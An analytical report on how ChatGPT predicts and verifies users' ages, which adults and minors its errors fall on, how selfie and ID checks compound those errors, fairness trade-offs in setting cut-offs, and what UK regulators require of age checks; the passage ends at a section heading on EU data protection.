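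In January 2026, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore their access. Under its current, narrower terms, adults who lost the adult version because of an updated prediction can verify their age at any time, but others can do so only if the check is available for their account. An adult whose new account had the teen settings from the start may therefore have no way to verify. OpenAI also warns that its mobile apps sometimes show the verification option to people who can't use it.

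An adult who declines the age check keeps the account, but with teen settings for as long as OpenAI's prediction stays the same. Failing the check can have the same result. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, users who reach the limit on unsuccessful attempts have to contact support. People can also email OpenAI to object to its use of their data for age prediction, and UK users can submit a complaint form under the Online Safety Act. OpenAI says it will review those complaints, but it doesn't promise to determine the person's age.

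The rules are stricter in Italy, where users must verify their age by a deadline and Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID. OpenAI deactivates the accounts of people who miss the deadline. They can regain access through a separate check by the payments company Stripe, but this doesn't change their age category, so an adult misclassified as a minor must then verify with Persona too.

### What a restricted adult loses

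Adults mistaken for minors most clearly lose access to sexual role play and graphic material. Less obviously, a novelist could lose help with a chapter that depicts a suicide. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), says that an adult can ask for help with such a story, but that ChatGPT should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing.

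OpenAI also tells its models to take extra care with minors on drugs, dangerous activities, body image and disordered eating. An adult who asks how a party drug interacts with her antidepressant may need a franker answer than a cautious model would give a 14-year-old. No published test compares the adult and teen versions on adults' health questions, so it is unclear how much franker the adult version is. The teen version does not block health topics altogether, and OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists connected medical records among the features open to eligible American teenagers.

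An adult mistaken for a minor can't simply opt out of the restrictions, because teen account holders cannot turn off the sensitive content filter themselves, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*.

Mistaking an adult for a minor could matter most in a crisis. Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities. He doesn't say whether a predicted age is enough to trigger this. If it is, OpenAI could apply the same procedure to a 30-year-old it had misclassified as a minor.

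### When the selfie repeats the mistake

The selfie check estimates age from a face instead of from account use, and face estimators are also less accurate for some groups than for others. A high cut-off would make Persona reject many young adults, but OpenAI's help pages don't include the cut-off or the error rates.

The games platform Roblox also uses Persona, and cites a margin of error of about 1.4 years for users under 18, according to S&P Global. That figure covers only minors, so it doesn't measure how often the software rejects a 19-year-old.

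The two guesses use different evidence, so they need not fail for the same groups. For example, there is no obvious reason why ChatGPT would wrongly flag as minors the young East European men whom face software challenged most often in NIST's first tests. The errors are more likely to overlap among adults just over 18, who are hard to tell from minors by their faces and, if they are students, by their questions too.

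### Who has a document to show

An ID can correct a bad guess from a face, but only for people who have one. The most recent detailed figures come from California. Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer (2026), in *Who Lacks ID and Proof of Citizenship in California Today?*, surveyed 1,561 adult citizens in November and December 2025:

| Group | No driver's license | No passport |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 53% |
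| Hispanic | 14% | 26% |
| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 19% | 7% |
| White | 3% | 19% |
| Income under $30,000 | 34% | 49% |
| Income over $100,000 | 2% | 5% |

Age and disability also made large differences. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 35% had no license, compared with about 8% of older adults. Among adults with disabilities, 22% had no license, compared with 8% of adults without disabilities.

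These figures overstate the problem for age checks, because Persona also accepts state ID cards, and about three-quarters of the Californians without a license had one. Only 1.5% of adult citizens in the state had no valid government photo ID. Rothschild and colleagues do not break that figure down by race, so the gaps in the table show which groups have fewer documents to choose from but not which groups are more likely to have none.

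The pattern is similar nationally. The Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement's *New CDCE Survey Shows Millions Lack ID as Voter ID Laws Spread* uses a 2023 survey to estimate that 2.6 million American citizens have no government photo ID. Black people aged 18 to 29 were the group most likely to lack a license, at 30%.

Both surveys were about voting and left out noncitizens. The available figures for migrants are old. Pew Research Center (2005) found that 67% of Mexican migrants aged 18 to 29 in its survey had no US-issued photo ID, compared with 20% of those aged 55 or over. Persona lists passports and residency permits as examples of accepted documents, so some of these people could pass today. But someone without legal status can't get a residency permit and may be afraid to send a foreign passport to an American company.

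Transgender adults may have an ID that doesn't help them prove their age. The Movement Advancement Project, an American policy research group, estimates that 68% of transgender people lack a valid and accurate driver's license, while about 12% of all adults lack a valid one. The 68% figure doesn't measure how many would fail an age check, because a wrong sex marker doesn't change the date of birth, and OpenAI doesn't state that the name on the ID must match the account. The photograph is more likely to cause difficulty, since a selfie taken after transition may not match a picture taken before it. Sending the ID can also reveal a former name.

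### How the two errors multiply

The share of a group's adults who stay restricted by mistake is:

misflag rate × chance that a misflagged adult fails or abandons the check

Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT wrongly flags 5% of adults in group X and 10% in group Y as minors. Of those flagged, 20% in X and 30% in Y never start the age check. The selfie software rejects 20% of the remaining adults in X and 40% in Y. Rejected adults must then send an ID, but a quarter of them in X and half in Y have no usable document. Everyone who has one passes.

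| Per 100,000 adults | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Misflagged | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Never start the check | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Start, but fail the selfie | 800 | 2,800 |
| Fail the selfie and have no usable ID | 200 | 1,400 |
| Stay restricted | 1,200 | 4,400 |

A misflagged adult has a 24% chance of staying restricted in group X and a 44% chance in group Y. Multiplying by the misflag rates shows that 1.2% of all adults in group X and 4.4% in group Y are misflagged and stay restricted. Adults in group Y are twice as likely as those in group X to be misflagged, and 3.7 times as likely to end up wrongly restricted.

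In both groups, most of the adults who stay restricted never started the check, so better face software alone would help only a minority of them. A company that studied only the people who failed the check would also miss most of the adults who stay restricted.

Estimating each group's misflag rate from successful corrections would also be misleading. Persona would confirm 3,800 adults in group X and 5,600 in group Y, only about 1.5 times as many. OpenAI would underestimate the difference between the groups because these counts would leave out the adults who gave up.

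The second rate in the formula has to be measured among misflagged adults rather than all adults in the group. Suppose half of a group is young, and 18% of them are misflagged, of whom 50% fail or abandon the check. In the older half, 2% are misflagged, of whom 20% fail or abandon it. Multiplying the group's average rates, 10% and 35%, gives 3.5% who stay restricted. The true figure is 4.7%, because the people most likely to be misflagged are also the least likely to pass the check. This pattern is plausible for ChatGPT because young adults are less likely to have a license.

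### The privacy cost of a correction

Adults whom the system classifies correctly don't have to prove anything, at least where verification is optional. To correct the mistake, a misflagged adult has to send an image of their face, and perhaps a document with their legal name, to a company they may never have heard of. In the example, 4% of all adults in group X and 7% in group Y send a selfie because of OpenAI's mistake, so a group with a higher misflag rate loses more privacy even when every correction succeeds.

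OpenAI limits the exposure in several ways. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, OpenAI receives neither, and users may cover the number on their ID. But Persona does send OpenAI a date of birth or an age prediction, which is more than the yes-or-no answer TechRadar described. This gives OpenAI better evidence of the person's age, attached to an account that may also contain their medical worries and private arguments. Altman has called such accounts perhaps among the most personally sensitive that people will ever have.

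One user quoted by TechRadar said they would rather cancel their subscription and delete their account than send a selfie to verify their age. A few angry comments like this can't show how common the view is, but they are a reason to count abandoned checks separately from failed ones.

### Is a short inconvenience a fair price?

Altman concedes that asking adults for ID compromises their privacy and calls it "a worthy tradeoff" for protecting teenagers. There is a good case for this. Most adults have an ID, their account keeps working in the meantime, and they only need to pass one check. A teenager who is encouraged to starve or hurt herself may suffer irreversible harm. Few people would object to asking an adult for a two-minute selfie if that harm were the only alternative.

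The argument depends on adults completing the check, and OpenAI has not published a completion rate. The closest figures come from Roblox, which began requiring an age check for chat in January 2026. After one month, 45% of its 144 million daily users had completed one, according to Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026). Heise online's *Roblox* reported that the share was 51% by the end of March.

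Even that increase is smaller than it looks. Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) gives an average of 132 million daily users for the quarter, compared with 144 million in the earlier figure. On these totals, the number of checked users rose only from about 65 million to 67 million. Roblox also acknowledged that the checks slowed its growth more than it expected.

About half of Roblox's users did not complete its age check, even though they lost a major feature, chat, so a company can't assume that nearly everyone will use a correction just because it exists. The share of misflagged adults who would skip a check on ChatGPT may be different, because Roblox's users include many children and some people may not care about chat. Adults have more documents and may want their settings back, but someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for recipes may not bother.

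Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, counted more than 69 million completed age checks across 32 services in the second half of 2025. This shows that checks can work at scale, but the count leaves out people who gave up. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, point out that low acceptance can hinder uptake and encourage people to get around the checks, which would also make the checks less useful for protecting children.

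The defence that a mistaken restriction is short and easy to reverse is sound for adults who can and do verify quickly. For those who can't, the restriction is hard to reverse, and a defence of it has to weigh what they lose over months or years. Verification completion rates by age, race and disability would show how many adults this affects.

### Why a missed minor rarely asks for a correction

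A minor whom the system takes for an adult gets no notice and may prefer the adult version, so complaints are a poor measure of this error. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, Common Sense Media said outsiders still didn't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who gave a false age.

OpenAI warns the user and any linked parent about a week before it moves a known teen account to the adult version, according to its *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A teenager who is still under 18 can then verify their age to keep the protections.

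When a teenager is mistaken for an adult, the parent has the most reason to report it, but only the teenager can correct it, and the teenager may prefer the adult version. If a 16-year-old ignores the notice, the protections end, along with the parent's controls and safety alerts. The parent may send a new invitation to link the accounts, but the teenager has to accept it.

The selfie check can also replace a correct prediction with a lasting error. If ChatGPT correctly flags a 17-year-old as a minor and Persona's software then classifies her as an adult, OpenAI removes the teen settings and stops predicting her age. Later evidence from her account, such as a question about next year's school exams, would not prompt a new prediction.

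## Which errors a fair policy should equalise, and designs that come close

When one group of users contains a larger share of minors than another, an age check that misses some minors and wrongly flags some adults can't have the same error rates in both groups and also be right about the same share of the people it flags. A company has to decide which inequality to accept. There is a good case for limiting the share of minors missed in every group, because missed minors face more serious harm than wrongly flagged adults and rarely ask for a correction. Exact equality between groups is a worse goal, since a company can reach it by protecting some teenagers less.

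### Five definitions of a fair age check

A fair age check could mean at least five things:

- equal missed-minor rates, so that teenagers in every group are equally likely to go unprotected
- equal misflag rates, so that adults in every group are equally likely to face needless restrictions
- equality of both rates at once
- calibration within each group, so that a 30% chance of being a minor means 30% for everyone
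- the best possible treatment of the worst-served group, whose error rate should be as low as the company can make it

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call equality of both rates "equalized odds". They also propose a weaker standard, "equal opportunity", which applies only to people who qualify for an advantage, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. For age checks, this standard is ambiguous because the advantage could be protection, which would require equal missed-minor rates, or full access, which would require equal misflag rates.

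They reject the simpler idea that a system should flag the same share of every group. If one group has a higher share of minors, even a perfect age check would fail that test.

Much of the debate about these definitions concerned COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true, because equally reliable ratings produce unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

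### Why the definitions conflict

Age checks have the same problem wherever one group of users is younger than another. In this example, the missed-minor rate is 10% and the misflag rate is 5% in two groups of 10,000 users each:

| | Group with 20% minors | Group with 5% minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged | 1,800 of 2,000 | 450 of 500 |
| Adults flagged | 400 of 8,000 | 475 of 9,500 |
| Share of flagged users who are minors | 82% | 49% |

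The error rate for teenagers is the same in both groups, as is the error rate for adults, but a flag is usually right in the younger group and wrong about half the time in the older one. The error rates matter most to individual users, while a company deciding what to do with flagged accounts needs to consider how many of the flags are correct. Disabling flagged accounts, as Anthropic does, would be hard to defend in a group where about half of them belong to adults.

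Chouldechova's formula connects these quantities. If m is the share of minors in a group and c is the share of flagged users who are minors, then:

misflag rate = m / (1 − m) × (1 − c) / c × (1 − missed-minor rate)

To make 82% of flags in the older group correct while still missing 10% of its minors, the company would have to cut the share of that group's adults it wrongly flags from 5% to about 1.1%. Adults in the younger group would then be nearly five times as likely as those in the older group to face needless restrictions.

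Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about probability scores. They wanted scores to be calibrated in each group, and they also wanted minors to have the same average score in every group, and adults likewise. In a calibrated group, the average score of all users equals the share of minors. If minors average x and adults average y, then:

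m = m × x + (1 − m) × y, which gives y = (1 − x) × m / (1 − m)

If minors average 70% in both groups, adults must average 7.5% in the group with 20% minors and 1.6% in the group with 5%. The groups can match on both averages only if they have the same share of minors or if prediction is perfect, with minors averaging 100% and adults zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal shares or nearly perfect prediction.

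A service that has to make a yes-or-no decision faces this difficulty even when groups have equal shares of minors. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that two groups with the same average score can have different error rates at the same cut-off if one group's scores are more spread out.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that calibrated scores can sometimes give equal error rates at a single cut-off, and identifies when, though the scores may have to leave out useful information. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) looks for the best way to keep scores calibrated while equalising a weighted sum of the two error rates, and arrives at a method that withholds evidence about randomly chosen people. An age check using this method might have strong evidence that a user is 14 but discard it at random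 and give her the average score for her group, which few parents would call fair.

### Setting the cut-off by the two harms

A company can also start from the harm that each mistake does. Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, La the harm of restricting an adult needlessly, and Lm the harm of missing a minor. Treating the user as a minor has an expected harm of (1 − p) × La, and treating them as an adult has an expected harm of p × Lm. The restriction does less harm when (1 − p) × La is smaller than p × Lm, which is when:

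p > La / (La + Lm)

If missing a minor is nine times as harmful as restricting an adult, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. This cut-off is a probability, whereas those in earlier sections are in years, and a lower one is more cautious. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a more general formula that includes the benefits of correct decisions. It gives the same answer if La and Lm measure how much worse off a person is with the wrong treatment than with the right one.

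Any cut-off implies a relative weight for the two harms. A cut-off of 50% treats them as equal, and one of 1% treats a missed minor as 99 times worse. OpenAI defaults to a safer experience when it is not confident of a user's age, which implies a cut-off below 50% but not how far below. Altman writes that "if there is doubt" the company will use the under-18 version. Taken literally, that would put almost every account without a verified age in that version, since there is nearly always some doubt.

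The right ratio also depends on how well the safeguards work. If the teen version prevented only half as much harm as the company had assumed, Lm would fall from nine times La to four and a half times, and the cut-off would rise to 18%. The missed alerts that Fowler describes are therefore a reason to restrict fewer adults until OpenAI fixes them. La is also higher for adults who have no ID and can't reverse the mistake.

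A single probability of being under 18 also doesn't distinguish younger minors from older ones. If missing a 13-year-old is 20 times as harmful as restricting an adult, and missing a 17-year-old is three times as harmful, then a user with a 6% chance of being 13 should get the safeguards (0.06 × 20 is more than 0.94), but a user with a 15% chance of being 17 should not (0.15 × 3 is less than 0.85). A company that used only the overall probability would treat the second user as the one more in need of safeguards.

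### Calibration, and what it leaves unequal

The cost rule works for a group only if the group's probabilities are right. If 25% of the users who score 10% in one group are in fact minors, a 10% cut-off affects that group as a 25% cut-off would affect a group with accurate scores. A 10% cut-off is meant to treat a missed minor as nine times as harmful as a misflagged adult, but for this group the ratio would be only three. The company would unintentionally give protecting that group's teenagers a third of the weight it gives protecting other teenagers.

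Checking calibration requires true ages. A teenager who gave a false date of birth and was never caught counts as an adult in the company's records, so scores can match the records and still be too low. If false dates are more common in one group, its scores will be further off. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of problem label bias. To detect it, a company would need independently verified ages for a sample of users from each group.

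Error rates can differ widely between groups even when the model is calibrated in each. Groups P and Q in the next table each have 10% minors, but the model has much better evidence about P. The model's scores are calibrated in both groups, and the cut-off is 10%.

| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a high score | 10% of users, score 82% | 20% of users, score 30% |
| Users with a low score | 90% of users, score 2% | 80% of users, score 5% |
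| Missed-minor rate | 18% | 40% |
| Misflag rate | 2% | 16% |

Both teenagers and adults are worse off in group Q. If a missed minor counts as nine units of harm and a misflagged adult as one, mistakes cause 18 units of harm per 100 users in P and 50 in Q.

In the extreme case, a model might have no information that separates minors from adults in a group where 8% of users are minors. Giving everyone a score of 8% would be perfectly calibrated, but if that score fell below the threshold for restrictions, every minor in the group would go unprotected. If the share were 12% and that exceeded the threshold, every adult would be restricted. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a similar example to show that a court could deliberately discriminate with calibrated scores by ignoring all information that distinguishes high-risk from low-risk members of a group it wants to favour. Negligence can have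 the same result, so a company shouldn't offer calibration alone as proof of fairness.

### A ceiling on missed minors instead of equality

Hardt and colleagues' method would equalise error rates by giving each group its own cut-offs, with some decisions made at random if necessary. To bring group Q's missed-minor rate down from 40% to group P's 18%, the company would have to flag everyone with a high score and a random 55% of those with a low one. Group Q's misflag rate would then rise from 16% to 62%. By the company's weights, harm per 100 users in the group would rise from 50 units to 72, so the group as a whole would be worse off, though its teenagers would be safer.

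The company could instead raise P's missed-minor rate to 40% by removing the safeguards from some of the minors it had correctly identified. This would help nobody in Q. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that it follows from measuring fairness only by the differences between groups.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) avoids levelling down by minimising the highest error rate of any group. The paper shows that no group has a higher error rate under this rule than under the best rule with equal error rates, and that some groups may have a lower one. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) extends the idea by then minimising the second-highest error rate, and so on, which would matter when comparing twelve groups, as NIST does.

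If the minimax rule counts only missed minors, a service can satisfy it trivially by treating everyone as a minor. Diana and colleagues therefore suggest capping one error rate in every group and minimising overall error under that cap. For an age check, the company could require that no group's missed-minor rate exceed, say, 20%, and then misflag as few adults as it can.

Capping the share of minors missed in each group suits age checks better than requiring equal error rates across groups. A cap directly limits the worse harm and lets any group's rate fall below the limit. It also counters a commercial incentive to miss minors. Teen accounts on ChatGPT carry no ads, so OpenAI can lose revenue when it misflags an adult and gain some when it misses a minor.

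Hardt and colleagues argue that their standard shifts the burden of poor predictions to the decision maker, who can respond by collecting better data. In group Q, though, the group's own adults would bear most of that burden at first. The ceiling has the same weakness, since a limit of 20% would raise Q's misflag rate to about 58% unless the evidence improved. A company should therefore publish both rates and, if either shows a large gap, look for better evidence about that group.

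*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), an earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, notes that error rates can match overall and still differ in finer subgroups. A face estimator could miss equal shares of East Asian and East European teenagers while missing far more girls than boys in both groups, so a ceiling should apply at least to each combination of sex and origin. The groups can't be too small, though, because a company can't tell from a few dozen tested teenagers whether a rate is 2% or 8%.

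### One higher cut-off for everyone

The simplest way to protect the worst-served teenagers is to raise the age at which the software accepts anyone as an adult. In the earlier worked example, the software had no bias for group A and overestimated group B's ages by two years. Raising the cut-off from 21 to 25 has these effects:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-year-olds missed | 4.8% → 0.1% | 15.9% → 1.0% |
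| 22-year-olds misflagged | 37% → 84% | 16% → 63% |

Teenagers in both groups benefit, and those in group B benefit about three times as much. Young adults are worse off, especially those who have no ID or won't send one.

With equal numbers of 16- and 22-year-olds, and a missed minor counted as nine times as harmful as an adult mistaken for a minor, the higher cut-off prevents 134 units of harm per 100 teenagers in group B and adds 47 per 100 young adults. In group A it prevents 42 and adds 47. The change is clearly worthwhile for B but slightly harmful for A, so young adults in group A would face more checks mainly because the software misjudges ages in group B. That is a serious objection, but a company can apply this design immediately and without knowing anyone's race or sex.

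### A separate cut-off for each group

A company that knew each user's group could give both groups the same error rates by setting the cut-off at 21 for group A and 23 for group B. Group B's teenagers would be better protected, but its young adults would lose the easier access that the software's mistake had given them.

Using two cut-offs is fairer than it may sound, because both correspond to the same evidence about age. An estimate of 23 in group B means what an estimate of 21 means in group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a similar adjustment in criminal justice, where women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffend about as often as men with a score of five. A court that ignored sex would detain women who are less dangerous than some of the men it releases.

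The case for correcting a biased estimate does not extend to random flagging in group Q, which would treat two users with the same 5% chance of being minors differently because of their group.

Even accurate probabilities are open to objection if they use group membership. Two adults might show the same pattern of questions and hours of use, one that is 1.5 times as common among minors as among adults. If 20% of the first adult's group and 5% of the second's are minors, their probabilities of being minors are 27% and 7%. At a cut-off of 10%, the company would restrict only the first adult, although both behaved the same way. That may minimise total harm, but the restricted adult could reasonably object to being judged by other people's ages.

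The practical objections are harder to answer. OpenAI would have to ask a billion people for their race, sex or dialect, or guess these and add a second set of errors. People of mixed origin might fit none of the categories, and a teenager could claim to belong to whichever group had the lower cut-off. Hardt and colleagues point out that a model can still use group data indirectly after it is removed, because other features can reveal a person's group.

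Separate cut-offs may also be unlawful discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect race-specific cut-offs in American courts to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That guarantee binds government bodies, so a private chatbot company would mainly have to consider other discrimination laws.

Diana and colleagues' method needs group labels only for the training data, not for the people whom the finished model assesses, so a company could collect those labels from paid volunteers. Like retraining face estimators, such training can narrow the gaps only as far as the evidence allows.

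### Withholding judgement when unsure

A service can decide only the clear cases and ask other users for more evidence. This works well if the mistakes are mostly among the doubtful cases. *A-GE* (2026), a study of age checks that use motion-sensor data, found this pattern at every age limit it tested from 14 to 21. Its wrong classifications were on average close to the cut-off, and its correct ones were much further away.

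The pattern can fail in the group that most needs help. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that withholding judgement can widen gaps in accuracy between groups even as average accuracy improves. For example, a service with a cut-off of 21 might withhold judgement on estimates between 19 and 23. For group A's 16-year-olds, whose estimates average 16, the error rate among the decisions it still makes falls from 4.8% to 1.2%. If another group's 16-year-olds have an average estimate of 22, with the same spread, the error rate rises from 63% to 70%. Withholding judgement removes 57% of the correct decisions about them but only 41% of the wrong ones, because a larger share of the correct decisions were based on estimates near the cut-off.

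In NIST's 2024 results, Neurotechnology's algorithm placed most 17-year-old West African boys well above any age range that would be treated as doubtful.

The teenagers in the second group may still benefit, depending on which settings those still waiting for a decision get. The group's missed-minor rate falls from 63% to 37% if they get the safeguards, but rises to 84% if they get full access. OpenAI's safer default is the better choice here, and a company should count undecided users according to the settings they receive.

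The extra checks fall unequally on young adults. The rule would withhold judgement on 47% of group A's 22-year-olds and 32% of group B's. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* similarly notes that differences in who gets sent to manual review affect people directly. On balance, withholding judgement is a sensible addition to a system whose error rates are already similar across groups, but it can't repair one that makes high-confidence errors about some groups.

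### Combining independent evidence

Better evidence is the only change to the age check itself that could help both the teenagers and the adults in group Q. If the model's scores became as informative about Q as they are about P, the harm in Q would fall from 50 units per 100 users to 18, and nobody in P would be worse off. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports this by proving that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers come closer to treating people with the same true probability alike, both overall and within each group. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) likewise treats a lack of information about a group as a source of unfairness that neither a shared cut-off nor forced equality can fix.

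The simplest form is to repeat a measurement. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) estimates whether someone is an adult from photographs of the back of the hand, and averages the results of several photographs. It wrongly accepted 6% of 16- and 17-year-olds with one photograph, 2.2% with two, and none with four. The share of adults who passed stayed at about 48%, so more than half would have needed another check. The system accepted people only if their estimated probability of being an adult was at least 92.3%. If its probabilities were calibrated, that threshold would suit a company that considers a missed minor 12 times as harmful as a misflagged adult.

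The study found no significant difference between skin-tone groups in how well the system separated minors from adults. This is encouraging, but the result applies to one set of images and does not show whether the system missed minors at the same rate in each group at the chosen cut-off.

Several photographs of one hand are not independent evidence, because a teenager whose hand looks adult will probably look adult in all of them. A face and an account history are closer to independent. If each of two independent checks wrongly accepts 10% of minors in one group and 30% in another, requiring both to accept reduces those rates to 1% and 9%. But if each also rejects 20% of adults, 36% of adults will fail at least one. Combining all the evidence into one probability can avoid some of these rejections, because strong evidence from one source can outweigh mild doubt from the other.

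ChatGPT's correction process lets the result of Persona's selfie check override all the account data, rather than weighing the evidence in this way. It would be safer to treat a passport as conclusive proof of age and a selfie as one more piece of evidence.

This design collects more personal data from everyone, including the many users whose age the service had already guessed correctly. The privacy objection is strongest for groups like Q, because a company would want to collect the most data from the people it currently understands least, and some of them have good reasons to avoid surveillance. Asking for more data only in doubtful cases limits the intrusion but concentrates it on these groups.

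### Safeguards that depend on the probability

ChatGPT for Teens applies all its safeguards to every user whom OpenAI detects as under 18, as Constantin describes. But the harm of a mistake differs between safeguards, so a rule that weighs those harms gives each safeguard its own cut-off. An adult loses almost nothing by seeing an unneeded crisis hotline, but loses more by being unable to get help with a violent novel.

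The ratios in the next table are illustrative. It applies them to groups P and Q.

| Safeguard | Lm ÷ La | Cut-off | Minors missed, P and Q | Adults affected, P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline when a user mentions suicide | 99 | 1% | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
| No romantic language | 24 | 4% | 18% and 0% | 2% and 100% |
| No graphic violence | 9 | 10% | 18% and 40% | 2% and 16% |
| Homework reminders | 1 | 50% | 18% and 100% | 2% and 0% |

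Graded safeguards avoid an all-or-nothing decision for users in the middle range. A user with a 7% chance of being a minor would get no teen safeguards under a single 10% threshold, but with graded safeguards she would get the hotline and the ban on romantic language and keep everything else. Some minors would get fewer safeguards, such as a 17-year-old with a score of 15%, who would no longer get the homework reminders.

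Grading does not make the groups equal. In group Q, where the scores are bunched together, everyone gets the safeguards that place little burden on adults and nobody gets those with a high cut-off. Grading also needs calibrated scores across the whole range in every group, while a single switch needs them only around one cut-off. This is the main objection to grading, because no public evidence shows that any chatbot's scores are calibrated well enough even for a single switch.

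Partial restrictions would also be harder to notice. An adult who is told that her account has moved to a teen version can contest the change, as OpenAI's help page explains, but one who only gets vaguer answers about drugs may never learn why. A company that applies its safeguards in levels should therefore show users which ones are active. Two or three levels would probably provide most of the benefit and be easier to explain and audit than a dozen separate cut-offs.

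### Strong protections for every user

Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest changing a decision so that mistakes do less harm, for example by supervising defendants in the community instead of jailing them. A chatbot company can do the same by giving every user the protections that take little away from adults, such as showing crisis hotlines, refusing to give self-harm methods and not encouraging emotional dependence.

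Better protections in the adult version most help minors whom the system mistakes for adults, so groups with many such minors benefit most. In the earlier example, the system missed 8% of group A's teenagers and 28% of group B's, and 13.2% of the answers group A's teenagers received were unsuitable, compared with 21.2% for group B's. If better protections cut the share of unsuitable answers in the adult version from 50% to 20%, these figures would fall to 10.8% and 12.8%. Teenagers in both groups would be safer, and the gap would shrink from 8 percentage points to 2, even if the age guesses were no more accurate.

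Putting everyone in the teen version would equalise both error rates, with no missed minors and every adult misflagged, but it would be levelling down on a very large scale. It would also defeat Altman's stated aim of treating adult users like adults. UK data-protection rules, as Lueks and colleagues describe them, let services that children are likely to use choose between treating all users as children and reliably telling children from adults. A chatbot provider can make that choice separately for each feature, for example by offering the hotline to everyone and keeping sexual role play behind an age check.

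If adults must prove their age to switch off a protection, those without an ID lose more, so the protections applied to everyone should be ones that few adults would want to switch off. The company would still have to infer users' ages for the other protections, and a limit on minors mistaken for adults in every group would matter most there.

Fowler argues for the opposite approach, that OpenAI should limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teen version. That would protect the teenagers OpenAI identified from answers that the current safeguards fail to stop. But an adult mistaken for a minor would lose the whole service, and a minor the system missed would still get the adult version, so differences between groups in the accuracy of age estimates would matter more than they do now.

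## What laws, standards and audits ask of age checks

The main rules on age checks in the UK, the EU, Australia and the US set no maximum missed-minor rate and no maximum gap between groups. British guidance comes closest by telling services to avoid "significant bias", but it doesn't specify how large a gap is significant. A service may therefore be able to comply without finding out which teenagers it misses most often. An independent audit could show this, though comparing two sexes and six regions of origin would require testing about 7,000 minors of a single age.

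### The UK's fairness criterion

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires some services to use age checks that are "highly effective" at telling children from adults. The duty covers pornography services and certain services where users see one another's posts, so it doesn't automatically cover a chatbot that talks with one person at a time.

Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) lists four criteria for age checks: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. To meet the fairness criterion, a service that uses AI needs evidence that developers trained and tested the software on a suitably diverse population, and that the results show no significant bias. The guidance gives no figure for an acceptable error rate or gap between demographic groups.

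Ofcom suggests two measures. A method has outcome parity if it produces equal numbers of positive or negative results for different groups, and error parity if it produces equal numbers of errors. Taken literally, both are poor tests. In the previous section's example, the system had the same two error rates in two groups of equal size, but one group had more minors. The system flagged 2,200 users and made 600 errors in that group, and flagged 925 users and made 525 errors in the other, so it would fail both tests. A system that missed 500 minors in one group and misflagged 500 adults in the other would have error parity. Ofcom would do better to ask for the two error rates separately.

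The fairness criterion also covers only how the method works internally. A user's lack of ID falls under accessibility, a principle that services should consider but, unlike a criterion, do not have to fulfil. The guidance is therefore weaker on differences in users' ability to correct a wrong age result than on differences in how likely they are to get one.

Ofcom chose principles over a numerical threshold, as Bristows' *The Safety Net* (2026) explains. Companies had asked for numbers, and Ofcom replied that such thresholds "may play a role" over time, according to Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness*. Flexible rules can accommodate new methods, and a fixed limit might discourage companies from improving once they met it.

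But the flexible approach has produced little evidence about demographic groups. In July 2026, Ofcom reported on how services were applying the guidance. Sixteen services mentioned demographic testing, but only two supplied accuracy figures by group. Several relied on their suppliers' tests without showing what data the suppliers had used, which Ofcom called a concern. Just under two-thirds of the services that estimated age from faces used a challenge age, most commonly 21. In the earlier worked example, that cut-off left a large gap between groups A and B.

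Ofcom leaves age inference, the kind of method ChatGPT uses, off its list of age-check methods capable of being highly effective. It tells services that rely on inference to replace or supplement it unless they have reliable evidence that it works.

The UK also plans to bar under-16s from certain social media services from spring 2027. In preparation, Ofcom published a *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*, the assessment identified four suitable methods: facial age estimation, banking checks, digital ID and photo ID. Telecompaper's summary mentions no error limit. It reports that 16- and 17-year-olds without a valid photo ID will probably have to take action to get access, even though they are old enough.

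### Data protection and the EU

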